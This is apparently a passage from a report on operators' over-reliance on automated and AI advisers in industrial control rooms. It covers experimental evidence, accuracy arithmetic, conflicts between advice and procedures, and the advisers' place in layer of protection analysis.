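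## Do operators rely too much on the advice?

The designers of the formaldehyde adviser built it for the upsets that participants faced, so that experiment shows little about how people handle bad advice. To study that, psychologists in Berlin made an aid fail on purpose in several experiments with a simulated process plant. They warned participants that the aid could be wrong and gave them the readings they needed to check it. Even so, the share who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from an eighth in one experiment to three-quarters in another.

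### Wrong advice, silence and good advice ignored

Psychologists call acting on wrong advice a commission error. For example, a broken flow meter might lead the formaldehyde adviser to recommend more nitrogen. An operator who looked at the tank pressure would see that it was normal and that the advice made no sense.

Missing a fault because the adviser gave no warning is an omission error. If the adviser's data feed froze on normal readings, its suggestion box would stay empty while the real pressure fell. An operator who took the empty box to mean that all was well might not look at the tank until the PAL01 alarm sounded. Both errors count as over-reliance only if evidence in the control room contradicts the adviser.

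Operators can also ignore correct advice that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, trace this under-use largely to false alarms, which designers can easily underestimate because real upsets are rare. Suppose an adviser checks the plant once a minute and wrongly reports a fault in one check out of a thousand. It will give about 43 false warnings in a 30-day month. If the plant has one real upset that month, an operator who ignores every warning will be right 43 times out of 44.

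Overconfidence is another cause. In *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*, some participants had an automated system that was better than they were at a detection task, but they trusted it about as much as they trusted themselves.

Both problems appeared in the formaldehyde experiment. Amazu and colleagues report that many participants with the adviser preferred the on-screen procedures, while others skipped crucial steps when using the adviser and failed to solve the problem.

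### A wrong diagnosis in a simulated plant

The Berlin experiments used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Automatic controls keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. When a valve sticks or a sensor fails, the operator has to choose the right repair order from a menu and control the affected system by hand during the 60-second repair.

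An aid displays a diagnosis of the fault, and the operator can check it by clicking on tank levels, flows and trend graphs. Each reading stays visible for only ten seconds, so the record of clicks shows what each operator opened before accepting a diagnosis.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students on the system and divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid, and the other three had aids that gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

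| What the aid did | Average time to identify a fault | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Named the fault | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Named the fault and recommended actions | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Named the fault and, if the operator agreed, carried out the actions | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

Without an aid, 13 of 14 people identified the same fault correctly. The aids clearly helped with the ordinary faults. People who had one were right almost every time, compared with about 91 per cent for people who didn't. The differences in the last column between the three aids could easily be due to chance.

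Skipped checks explain only part of the result. Eleven of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. People who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the numbers stopped fitting the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

The researchers then ran a second experiment, with 88 students, to find out what such people had noticed. They stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven people accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not checked everything, and four had opened all the necessary readings but could not recall them correctly. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a much lower one. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it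 anyway.

These are small numbers, but they weaken the case for requiring operators to open the relevant readings before accepting advice. A plant's logs would show that operators had opened the readings, even if they had taken nothing in.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested how people respond when an aid misses a fault as well as when it gives wrong advice. They analysed data from 23 students. All had been warned that the aid could fail, but only about half had experienced missed faults in training. The aid reported nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among those who had received only the warning, 80 per cent did not notice the fault before a reading went beyond the outer limit of its range, compared with 18 per cent of those who had practised with missed faults. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 22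 per cent of the warning-only group failed to notice it in time. The percentages are rough, with about ten people in each group, but experiencing one missed fault seems to have taught people to watch for others more effectively than the warning had.

### Why people stop checking

Checking takes effort and nearly always confirms the advice, so people do less of it over time. In the experiment with 56 students, participants gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential. Those with the most automated aid could confirm the most complex faults only by trying a control and watching the response, but they tended to skip this laborious check. The two-minute watch in the PAL01 procedure is a similar check, and an operator with a fast adviser will be tempted to skip it.

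Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, conclude from a review of experiments that operators monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. They found this in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not prevent it. An alarm flood creates these conditions and adds time pressure, which lowered decision quality in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*.

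Loss of skill is a slower cause of over-reliance. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hardest part of the job. The operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, but has had little practice because the automation did the routine work. The more reliable the automation is, the less practice the operator gets. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) still cites her for the point that automation can leave operators less prepared for failures.

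Bainbridge wrote about operators losing skills under automatic control, but an AI adviser extends the problem to diagnosis. Each time operators accept a correct diagnosis, they miss a chance to practise working out why, for example, tank pressure is falling. They need that skill to recognise when a diagnosis is wrong.

The Berlin results only partly support her. When the researchers took the aids away for the last 40 minutes, participants diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start, and faster. Only the participants whose aid had also carried out the actions did not get better at keeping the oxygen within limits. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their sessions lasted hours, whereas skills fade over months and years, so the experiment may well understate the loss.

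### Pilots and nuclear crews

Inaccurate aids can mislead experienced professionals as well as students, although professionals might be more likely to question them. In a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots had aids that identified where ice was forming on the aircraft. They made better decisions than without an aid when the information was right, and worse ones when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that something didn't fit. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended a response.

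In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) claim that the more an automated system does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They base the claim on their meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which measured the relationship between the amount of automation and performance with a rank correlation from −1 to 1. The average correlation was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when people had to take over after a breakdown.

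The harm looked greatest when a system went from describing the situation to recommending or taking actions, which would favour advisers that give only a diagnosis. However, only two of the six experiments that covered this step measured performance after a breakdown, and both were by members of the Berlin group. The students in the 2012 experiment also followed a wrong diagnosis about equally often whichever aid they had.

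The meta-analysis included few professionals in realistic settings. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a study meant to address this. Licensed nuclear crews ran procedures in a full-scope simulator, with a computerised procedure system that did more of the work in some conditions than in others. With more automation, the crews had better situation awareness and handled failures no worse.

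Wickens and colleagues replied that the fault was in a plant valve, and that the procedure system worked properly throughout. They also objected that the awareness test covered only whether crews knew which readings were important, not what the readings were, and that the crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. The point about the valve is strong, because operators can't rely too much on a system that is right. But the experiment is still somewhat encouraging for plants, because operators will face many equipment faults while their support system is working.

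*Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) came closer to testing a silent failure, although without an adviser. Two nuclear operators faced simulated accidents in which some displays falsely showed normal conditions. They noticed that some readings did not match their control actions and joked about a cyber-attack. With help from the automatic safety systems, they kept the core cooled in every run. They explained that their job was to follow the procedures, and that diagnosis normally comes after the plant is stable. This habit could protect a crew from a bad diagnosis whatever its source, but a study of two operators can't establish that.

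Evidence of this kind is accumulating slowly. Mancuso and colleagues reviewed 25 recent studies of AI decision support in control rooms that dealt with situation awareness, trust or explanations. They found that only 11 took a user-centred approach to assessing the system and that researchers seldom measured trust rigorously.

### What an imperfect adviser is worth

An operator can rely too much on an adviser and still do better with it than without it. Let p be the chance that the advice is right, a the chance that the operator accepts right advice, and r the chance that the operator replaces wrong advice with a right action. Then:

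joint accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Suppose the advice is right 90 per cent of the time, and the operator accepts 95 per cent of right advice and corrects 30 per cent of wrong advice. Their joint accuracy is then (0.90 × 0.95) + (0.10 × 0.30), or 88.5 per cent. The table applies these invented figures to 1,000 upsets. It also includes an operator working without advice, who is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not the adviser would have been right.

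| | Operator alone | Operator with adviser | Advice always followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled correctly when the advice is right (900 upsets) | 720 | 855 | 900 |
| Handled correctly when the advice is wrong (100 upsets) | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 800 | 885 | 900 |

With the adviser, the operator handles 85 more upsets in total, but 50 fewer of those in which the adviser is wrong. That loss can't be seen in an average, or in an experiment where the advice is always good. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) found the same pattern in an air traffic control task. People were more accurate with an aid than without one when the aid was right, but made more errors with it when it was wrong.

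The operator with the adviser also does slightly worse than the advice would alone. In the time-pressure study, too, people and automation together mostly performed worse than the automation alone. The operator adds accuracy only by correcting wrong advice more often than rejecting right advice, that is, if (1 − p) × r is larger than p × (1 − a). With the figures above, r would have to exceed 0.45. If the adviser were right 99 per cent of the time, an operator who rejected 5 per cent of its right advice would get about 50 upsets in 1,000 wrong that the adviser had right, and could correct at most ten of the adviser's errors.

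The formula weights all mistakes equally, so this is not enough reason to take the decision away from the operator. An operator who follows bad advice may lose the tank unless an automatic trip intervenes, which is much worse than the two minutes of extra troubleshooting that may result from rejecting good advice.

The relative harm of the two errors also matters when a plant tries to make its operators more sceptical, because sceptical operators reject more advice, both right and wrong. Suppose training doubles r from 0.3 to 0.6 but lowers a from 0.95 to 0.90. Joint accuracy falls from 0.885 to 0.87. In 1,000 upsets, the operators correct 30 more pieces of wrong advice and reject 45 more pieces of right advice. The training is still worthwhile if following wrong advice does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting right advice, as it very likely would for the methanol tank.

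The life-support results give a rough idea of realistic values. Of 42 people, 24 rejected the first wrong diagnosis, so r was at most 0.57, and people accepted nearly all the right diagnoses. With those values, an aid would need to be right about 79 per cent of the time for people using it to match the 91 per cent that people managed without one. But people would grow warier of an aid that failed so often, which would change r.

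### Practice with a failing adviser

Seeing the aid fail is the best-supported remedy for over-reliance. In the second Berlin experiment, the aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, two of those 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail.

In the groups that worked longest, trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even after it recovered, these participants opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent for people who had seen no failure. Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded in an earlier review that training cannot prevent biased use of decision aids. These later results suggest that practice can reduce this bias a good deal, at least within a session.

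But people learn to distrust only the function that failed. Bahner and colleagues found that practice with faults the aid had missed made people watch the plant more closely while the aid was silent. It did not make them less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, which 74 per cent of participants did, in almost equal numbers with and without the practice. In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but they paid no more attention to the plant while the aid was silent. Simulator training would therefore have to include both kinds of failure. It would also need plenty of correct advice, or operators might learn to ignore the aid altogether.

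### Explanations and confidence figures

Designers often hope that operators will question an adviser's advice if it comes with an explanation. The evidence for this is thin. Only seven of the 25 studies in the review by Mancuso and colleagues dealt with explanations, and some of those assessed the explanations by asking users how clear they were. But a clear explanation could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

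In the life-support experiments, participants already had readings that plainly contradicted the diagnosis, but many looked at them without taking them in. More text about the adviser's reasoning would give them more to skim. A better explanation might put the prediction next to the measurement. For example, the adviser could show that the nitrogen flow should have reached 5.6 m³/h by now if its diagnosis were right, but is still 3.1. The mismatch would be hard to miss, although a broken flow meter would make this display misleading too.

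A displayed confidence level could help operators decide when to check the advice. Suppose an adviser is right 90 per cent of the time. It marks 80 per cent of its advice as high confidence, and is right 97 per cent of the time in those cases and 62 per cent of the time in the rest. An operator who is right 80 per cent of the time alone, and follows only the high-confidence advice, would be right 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.8, or about 94 per cent, of the time, which is better than either the adviser or the operator could do separately.

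The gain depends on the adviser being less confident when it is wrong. For a fault its model doesn't cover, such as a blocked nitrogen pipe, the formaldehyde adviser might assign a high probability to a wrong diagnosis. The operator would then see a reassuring number when the diagnosis most needed checking.

### Judging first, and advice on request

Operators who form their own view before they see the advice have something to compare it with. In the time-pressure study, decision support reduced the harm from time pressure only when the advice came after the person's own assessment.

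Amazu and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the formaldehyde experiment. They recommend that the system not show its suggestions immediately, and that operators rely on their own judgement first and consult it only when they feel unable to solve the problem alone. This would give operators regular practice at diagnosis, which addresses part of Bainbridge's worry. If the system normally gives advice only on request, operators are also less likely to take the absence of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong.

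Giving advice only on request means losing the early warning, because an operator who doesn't yet know that something is wrong has no reason to ask. That warning probably accounted for part of the time that the formaldehyde adviser saved.

Advice on request also depends on people knowing when they need help. The participants who overrated themselves in the detection task would probably have asked too rarely. In an alarm flood like the one at the Toledo refinery, the operator who most needs advice may have no time to ask for it.

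A plant could keep most of the early warning by separating it from the recommendation. As soon as the adviser detected a conflict, it would show the operator that the nitrogen flow was lower than expected, along with the relevant readings. It would show its diagnosis and recommended action only when the operator entered a suspected cause or asked for help, or after 30 seconds if the operator had done neither. For the methanol tank, the delay would take up at most 30 seconds of the seven minutes after the first alarm, and none of that time if the warning came at least 30 seconds before the alarm.

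An earlier AutoCAMS experiment offers some support for a fixed delay. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) gave participants an aid that acted after a set time unless they vetoed it, so they could not make it act sooner by agreeing quickly. These participants spent longer checking the aid's diagnoses than participants whose aid left the actions to them. Manzey and colleagues caution that the two groups also differed in time pressure, so the delay may not fully explain the extra checking.

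## What should happen when the advice and the procedure disagree?

An adviser's recommendation may differ from the approved steps, whether it appears at once or only on request. The operator then has two sets of instructions and, in the methanol tank case, about seven minutes to act. Some differences affect the plant and others are only in wording or order, but an operator under pressure can't always tell them apart.

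### Real and apparent conflict

The advice and the procedure do not really conflict if following either would bring the plant to the same state soon enough. For example, when the pressure controller fails, the PAL01 procedure begins with two checks of the readings and then tells the operator to switch the nitrogen valve to manual. The adviser already has the readings, so it starts by telling the operator to turn off automatic control, which is the same action. Abbas and colleagues call the adviser's output a "pruned procedure", meaning the step that applies in the plant's current state, so many of its differences from the full text should be harmless.

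The advice and the procedure really conflict only when following them would leave the plant in different states. If the main nitrogen supply has failed, both lead the operator to switch to the backup, and they differ only in speed. If the valve is just slow, only the advice would lead the operator to switch supplies, and the switch would be unnecessary.

The nitrogen setting is a borderline case, because the adviser's 5.6 m³/h is just outside the written range. Abbas and colleagues explain that the written figure is a constant average, while the adviser's depends on the current state of the plant. Amazu and colleagues scored settings against the written range, and Abbas and colleagues also scored them against the adviser's value, so no participant could score perfectly on both.

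Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, divides conflicts between operators and automated systems into differences in observation, interpretation and action. A procedure and an adviser can differ in the same ways, and it helps to know where the conflict starts. Suppose the pressure controller fails while the nitrogen flow meter is stuck at a low reading. The operator sets the flow by hand and the pressure rises, so under the procedure the operator stays with the main supply. The adviser still has a low flow reading, so it recommends the backup. The operator could settle this by checking the meter.

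In an MIT doctoral thesis on alerting systems that contradict one another, Song (2002) identified sensor error and differences in logic as the two major causes. Comparing instruments can expose a sensor error, but a difference in logic remains even when every reading is correct, so someone has to decide which logic suits the plant's state.

Wen also proposes calculating the severity of a conflict from the distance d between the two actions, as S = e^d − 1. This is hard to apply to the tank because the result depends on the units. The adviser's 5.6 m³/h is 0.25 m³/h from the middle of the written range, which gives a severity of about 0.28. In litres an hour the same difference is 250, and the severity has more than 100 digits. Rescaling the measurements would fix that, but a large difference between two settings may still be harmless and a small one dangerous. The tank pressure five minutes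 after each action would be a better guide, although the operator would have to rely on the adviser's model to predict it.

### Participants who followed both

Some participants in the formaldehyde experiment tried to follow the adviser and the on-screen procedure at the same time. Amazu and colleagues report that this sometimes confused them, and that they saw conflicts between the two. They performed worse, trusted the adviser less, and stopped using it. The researchers attribute this partly to redundancy, because the two sources gave much the same information in different forms. So at least some of the conflicts participants saw were probably not real disagreements.

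Amazu and colleagues don't give the number of participants affected, and people who were already struggling may have been more likely to consult both sources. One of the six participants Abbas and colleagues studied closely used both, and followed the adviser's settings about as well as another who relied on the adviser alone. But checking one source against the other takes effort. Participants who thought it important to validate the adviser's suggestions opened more plant displays and spent longer looking at each point.

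An apparent conflict can do lasting harm if it leads the operator to stop using the adviser, because the operator then misses any good advice later in the upset.

### Which is more likely to be right?

Suppose a written procedure is right in 95 per cent of plant states and an adviser in 90 per cent, and that their errors are independent. Suppose also that in states the procedure's writers did not foresee, the procedure is right only 60 per cent of the time, while the adviser is as accurate as before. With these invented figures, 1,000 upsets of each kind would turn out as follows:

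| | States the procedure was written for | States it was not written for |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 855 | 540 |
| Only the procedure right | 95 | 60 |
| Only the adviser right | 45 | 360 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 40 |

If w is the chance that the written procedure is right and v the chance that the adviser is, then when exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the procedure is:

w × (1 − v) / [w × (1 − v) + v × (1 − w)]

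In the states the procedure was written for, this is 0.095 / 0.14, or about 68 per cent. In other states, the adviser is right in 360 of 420 cases, or about 86 per cent.

These results seem to suggest following the procedure in ordinary upsets and the adviser in unforeseen ones, but the operator may not know which kind of upset is occurring. If one upset in ten is unforeseen, the procedure is right in only about 54 per cent of the cases in which exactly one source is right. A disagreement is also a warning that the upset may be unforeseen, because unforeseen upsets make up 25 per cent of those cases, compared with 10 per cent of all upsets.

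The 86 per cent also depends on the adviser keeping its accuracy, and it may well not. States that the procedure's writers did not foresee were often missed by the adviser's designers too, especially if both worked from the same hazard analysis. For example, a blockage in a pipe shared by both nitrogen supplies would defeat both the PAL01 procedure and the adviser. If the adviser's accuracy fell to 50 per cent in such states, the procedure would again be more likely to be right, at 60 per cent. In some cases both would be wrong, and the operator might do best to shut the plant down instead.

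The better instruction to follow is sometimes the one less likely to be right. Suppose the procedure calls for setting the nitrogen flow by hand, and the adviser recommends the backup supply. With the invented costs from the earlier example, even if the procedure has a 68 per cent chance of being right, following it has an expected cost of about $33,000, compared with $10,000 for the backup. The difference arises because a wrong guess about the supply is so expensive.

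Agreement between the two sources can be reassuring only if they reach their answers separately. If their errors were independent, at least 855 of every 860 agreements in ordinary states would be right, or more than 99 per cent. An adviser that repeated the procedure would always agree with it, and the shared answer would be right only 95 per cent of the time, the same as the procedure alone. The formaldehyde adviser is partly independent of the procedure. Its designers based the diagnosis largely on the physics of the plant, but its advice takes the form of a procedure step, and both sources use the same flow meter. If a language model has retrieved its answer from the procedure library, agreement shows little more than that the model copied the text correctly.

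### Who decides?

A plant can decide in advance which instruction operators should follow, and two cases show how the possible rules differ. The first is a fast upset in which the main nitrogen supply fails and the operator has seven minutes to respond. In the second, the procedure is outdated because engineers have fitted a larger methanol pump. The tank now needs 6.5 Nm³/h of nitrogen, but the written range is still 5.2 to 5.5.

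The simplest rule is that the procedure always prevails. In the fast upset, this rule delays the response but probably doesn't lose the tank, since the two-minute watch and the two-minute start of the backup leave about three minutes for everything else. In the case of the outdated range, the operator has to set the wrong flow even if the adviser has calculated the right one. Such an error can last for years, as it did at Texas City.

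An adviser can still be useful under this rule if it describes the situation and leaves the instructions to the procedure. *White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems* (Kuchar, 1998) describes a similar division between two systems that warn pilots about the ground. The newer one displays dangerous terrain and alerts pilots to it, but does not give commands for avoiding it. The two systems can still conflict when terrain appears on the newer display but the older system gives no alert, and the pilot then has to decide which to trust.

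Alternatively, the adviser could choose among approved steps but recommend nothing else. This suits the fast upset, because switching to the backup is already step 8. However, engineers approved step 8 for use after the two-minute watch, so they would also have to approve jumping ahead to it and specify which readings justify doing so. The restriction does not help with the outdated range, since the adviser could recommend only 5.2 to 5.5. At best, the adviser could warn the operator that no approved setting is likely to restore the pressure.

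Sending disagreements to a supervisor gives the plant a better chance of catching the outdated range. The supervisor may know about the new pump, and can authorise a different flow and have someone correct the document. Wen similarly suggests a prompt ruling by a person outside the human-AI system, and argues that AI should not have priority over people because it makes no value judgements. That argument is stronger when the disagreement involves a trade-off, such as whether to inject emergency water early, than when it is about a fact, such as whether the nitrogen supply has failed.

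In the fast upset, a three-minute call would use up all the spare time unless the operator kept following the written steps while waiting. Operators may also fail to call, or may not follow the ruling they receive. During the alarm flood in the formaldehyde experiment, participants sometimes did not call the supervisor, and none followed the supervisor's advice to concentrate only on the reactor alarm.

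US regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x) allows a nuclear plant in an emergency to depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications (the operating limits in its licence). The action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent action within those conditions and limits that would give adequate or equivalent protection. Under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator, at a minimum, must approve the departure beforehand.

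The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft issued for comment, explains that the lowest-ranking person who may approve such a departure is a senior operator. If more senior staff are available, they make the decision, and they need neither an operator's licence nor a senior operator's agreement. Some plants had used a security-plan template that also required the emergency director to get a senior operator's approval, which the commission considered acceptable but not compulsory. Requiring that approval seems wiser when AI advice conflicts with a procedure, because the most senior person available may know less about the state of the reactor than the operator does.

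A newer set of rules for commercial nuclear plants, in the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, keeps the same exception and lets a "generally licensed reactor operator" approve the departure at some plants. Both versions leave the approval to a person. An AI adviser could suggest a departure, or make one unnecessary by quickly finding a permitted action the crew had overlooked. These rules cover licence limits, not every step in a procedure, and they don't apply to chemical plants. But a chemical plant could likewise name in advance who may approve a departure and on what grounds.

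The last option is to let the operator decide. This takes the least time, but the result depends on who is on shift. An operator who knew about the new pump would probably accept the higher flow, while a relief operator might not. The nuclear crews in the simulator study mostly made good judgments about when to depart from the written steps, but the operators at Texas City did not.

An operator who is free to choose may also combine parts of both instructions. Kuchar gives the example of a pilot whose standard procedure calls for a climbing turn while the collision-avoidance system commands a climb. The system assumes a climb without a turn, so doing both, which looks sensible, may not give the pilot enough vertical separation. Similarly, an operator might use the adviser's nitrogen flow with the procedure's pump power, although nobody has checked that combination.

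For the methanol tank, a mixture of these rules would probably work best. The operator would follow the written procedure by default, and the adviser could recommend approved steps and approved jumps between them. If it recommended anything else, the operator would call the supervisor and continue the procedure while waiting, unless the next step looked dangerous or hard to undo. Engineers would review every disagreement afterwards. Repeated disagreements over one step would mean the step or the adviser needed correcting.

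### Matching the display to the procedure

Better displays can prevent many apparent conflicts. Amazu and colleagues recommend using the same names on the display and in the procedure, and giving values to the same number of decimal places. If the procedure uses the phrase "switch the nitrogen valve to manual", the adviser should not use "turn off automatic control". They prefer the terms operators already use with one another, and advise retraining operators whenever the terms change.

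They also recommend that double-clicking an alarm open its procedure, and that procedures link to any others they refer to. An adviser could link to the procedure in the same way, highlighting step 8 in the approved text and marking the steps it had skipped, with the reading that justified skipping each one. The operator would then have one set of instructions to follow, rather than a procedure and a separate box of advice. The display should still make real differences stand out, for instance by showing "adviser 5.6, procedure 5.2 to 5.5" beside the step.

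The display should also show the evidence behind the advice. *Designing situation displays to promote conformance to automatic alerts* describes a flight-simulator study in which some displays explained the reason for an alert, while others encouraged pilots to use a different basis for their decision. The tank example has a similar mismatch, because the procedure has the operator watch the pressure while the adviser changes its diagnosis because of the flow. Unless the flow is on the screen beside the advice, the operator may see no reason for the recommendation to switch to the backup.

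Operators also need to know whether an action has worked. Amazu and colleagues found that participants were often unsure what effect an action had had, thought it had failed, and tried other actions that were sometimes wrong. An early version of the adviser had no button for accepting a suggestion, and some participants went back to the on-screen procedures out of frustration. The researchers recommend feedback after each action, preferably in short messages, because operators already have too many alarms. After a manual setting, the display might read "flow 5.4, pressure rising, keep watching for 90 seconds". If the pressure were falling after that time, both the procedure and the adviser would direct the operator to the backup supply.

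## How do advice, procedures and automatic safety systems protect a plant together?

If neither the procedure nor the adviser leads the operator to the right action in time, the plant has to rely on automatic equipment. This is usually a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves that is separate from normal control and brings the plant to a safe state. Engineers decide how reliable it must be by estimating how often the protections before it will all fail, and an adviser can make those failures rarer or more common.

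### Multiplying the layers

The usual method is called layer of protection analysis. Analysts pick one accident and estimate how often an upset that could cause it begins. They then multiply by each protection layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the safeguard does not work when it is needed:

accidents per year = upsets per year × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, gives a fuller version of the calculation. It also multiplies by the chance of conditions that the accident needs, such as an ignition source, and adds up the results for every kind of upset that could cause the same accident. Analysts compare the total with a target and, if it is too high, add or improve a layer of protection.

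Suppose an upset occurs once every ten years, the operator fails to deal with it one time in ten, and the safety instrumented system fails one time in a hundred. The plant can then expect 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one every 10,000 years. These figures are illustrative, but the upset rate is plausible. Under the guidance, analysts can't assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years).

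The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Each layer must also be independent of whatever started the upset. If a stuck sensor causes the upset and also keeps the alarm from sounding, the operator will fail nearly every time rather than one time in ten.

The guidance also requires a layer to be testable, auditable and able to prevent the accident on its own, which means detecting the danger, deciding what to do and doing it. A written procedure can't detect danger or act on it, so it gets no separate probability of failure on demand (PFD). Instead, its quality is factored into the operator's PFD.

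### When the operator's response counts

An operator's response to an alarm can be a protection layer, commonly with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. If the alarm comes through the ordinary control system, the British guidance does not allow a PFD lower than 0.1. It treats the layer as a sensor, an alarm display, an operator and a valve or pump, none of which can be the part whose failure started the upset.

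Lecture slides from Purdue University add further conditions. The alarm must sound, not just appear as a reading, where someone is always on duty. The operator needs a procedure, training and about 20 minutes before the situation becomes hazardous. Analysts should count the operator only once, however many alarms there are.

The methanol tank's seven minutes are well below the Purdue figure of 20, so an analyst using that figure would give the PAL01 response no credit, even though nearly all the participants in the formaldehyde experiment coped with the failed pressure controller. Under the British guidance, analysts work out case by case whether the operator has time to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before the process passes the point of no return. The guidance advises caution about giving any credit if the operator may have to consult a supervisor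 first. A plant that refers disagreements between the adviser and the procedure to a supervisor should therefore check that the operator would still have enough time to respond after the consultation.

Alarm floods also weaken the case for assuming a 0.1 chance of failure. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, a paper from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, considers how alarm floods and nuisance alarms affect the operator's response. It would be optimistic to assume the same chance of failure in a flood like the one at the Toledo refinery as on a quiet shift with one alarm.

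### What an adviser does to the calculation

Suppose an adviser speeds up the diagnosis and cuts the operator's PFD from 0.1 to 0.05. The accident rate halves.

Suppose that one upset in five begins when a sensor that the adviser also reads sticks at a normal value. A separate alarm sounds, but the adviser indicates normal operation and the operator believes it. The operator then fails in all of these upsets and in 5 per cent of the others, so the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is (0.8 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.24.

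| | Operator's PFD | Accidents a year | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Adviser, no shared sensor failures | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| Adviser misled in one upset in five | 0.24 | 0.00024 | 4,200 years |

With the shared sensor, the plant is worse off than it was without an adviser. The operators might well think highly of the adviser anyway, because it helps in four upsets out of five. On these figures, it reduces the accident rate only if fewer than about 5 per cent of upsets begin with a failure that also misleads the adviser.

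It is pessimistic to assume that the operator always believes the adviser. If operators were misled in fewer than 30 per cent of the sensor upsets, the adviser would still be worth having. In the Berlin life-support experiments, the rate was 80 per cent for people who had only been warned about missed faults and 18 per cent for those who had practised with them. Applied here, the first rate would give a PFD of 0.20, which is worse than having no adviser, and the second about 0.08, which is better. The groups were small and the task was different, so this is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that training could determine whether an adviser makes a plant safer.

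*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) applies layer of protection analysis to people working with AI, and warns that adding human actions may backfire because each one is tied to an AI failure. Yet its formula multiplies four layers as if they were independent, including the operator's response to an alarm and a manual shutdown. But an operator who has dismissed the alarm on the AI's advice is unlikely to shut the plant down soon afterwards.

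Bad advice can also start an upset. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) points out that an operator's action can start an accident as well as prevent one. Under the simplest approach in the British guidance, analysts don't count on people to catch their own mistakes, which leaves only the safety instrumented system to prevent an accident. One extra upset every 200 years would then add 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005 accidents a year, which cancels the adviser's whole benefit in the example.

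### Keeping the adviser apart from the safety system

The risk is much higher if the safety instrumented system relies on the same stuck sensor. The adviser, the operator and the trip would then all fail together in one upset in five, or once every 50 years.

Something like this happened at Buncefield, without an AI adviser. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the accident, petrol was flowing into a storage tank on 11 December 2005 when the tank's level gauge stuck at 3.05 a.m. The control-room display and three alarms depended on that gauge, and the staff habitually waited for alarms. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves, but its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The installers left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it only prevented tampering. Petrol overflowed from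 5.37 a.m. and exploded shortly after 6 a.m., injuring more than 40 people.

An adviser that relied only on the gauge would have been wrong too. One that also tracked the flow into the tank could have detected the failure, because the gauge reading had stopped rising while petrol was still arriving. However, some tank monitoring systems already detect stuck gauges without AI.

It is safer for the adviser to work from instruments other than the safety system's sensors. If its advice depends on a safety sensor, a single failure can both mislead the operator and disable the trip. If the adviser uses the safety sensors at all, it is safer to use them only to flag a mismatch with the ordinary sensors, which might expose a fault. A one-way copy of the reading allows this comparison and can't stop the trip from working.

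The adviser should not run on the safety system's processors. If they shared processors, a crash or a faulty update could stop both, and engineers would have to review every change to the adviser as a change to the safety system. Developers may want to retrain an adviser often, but a safety system should rarely change.

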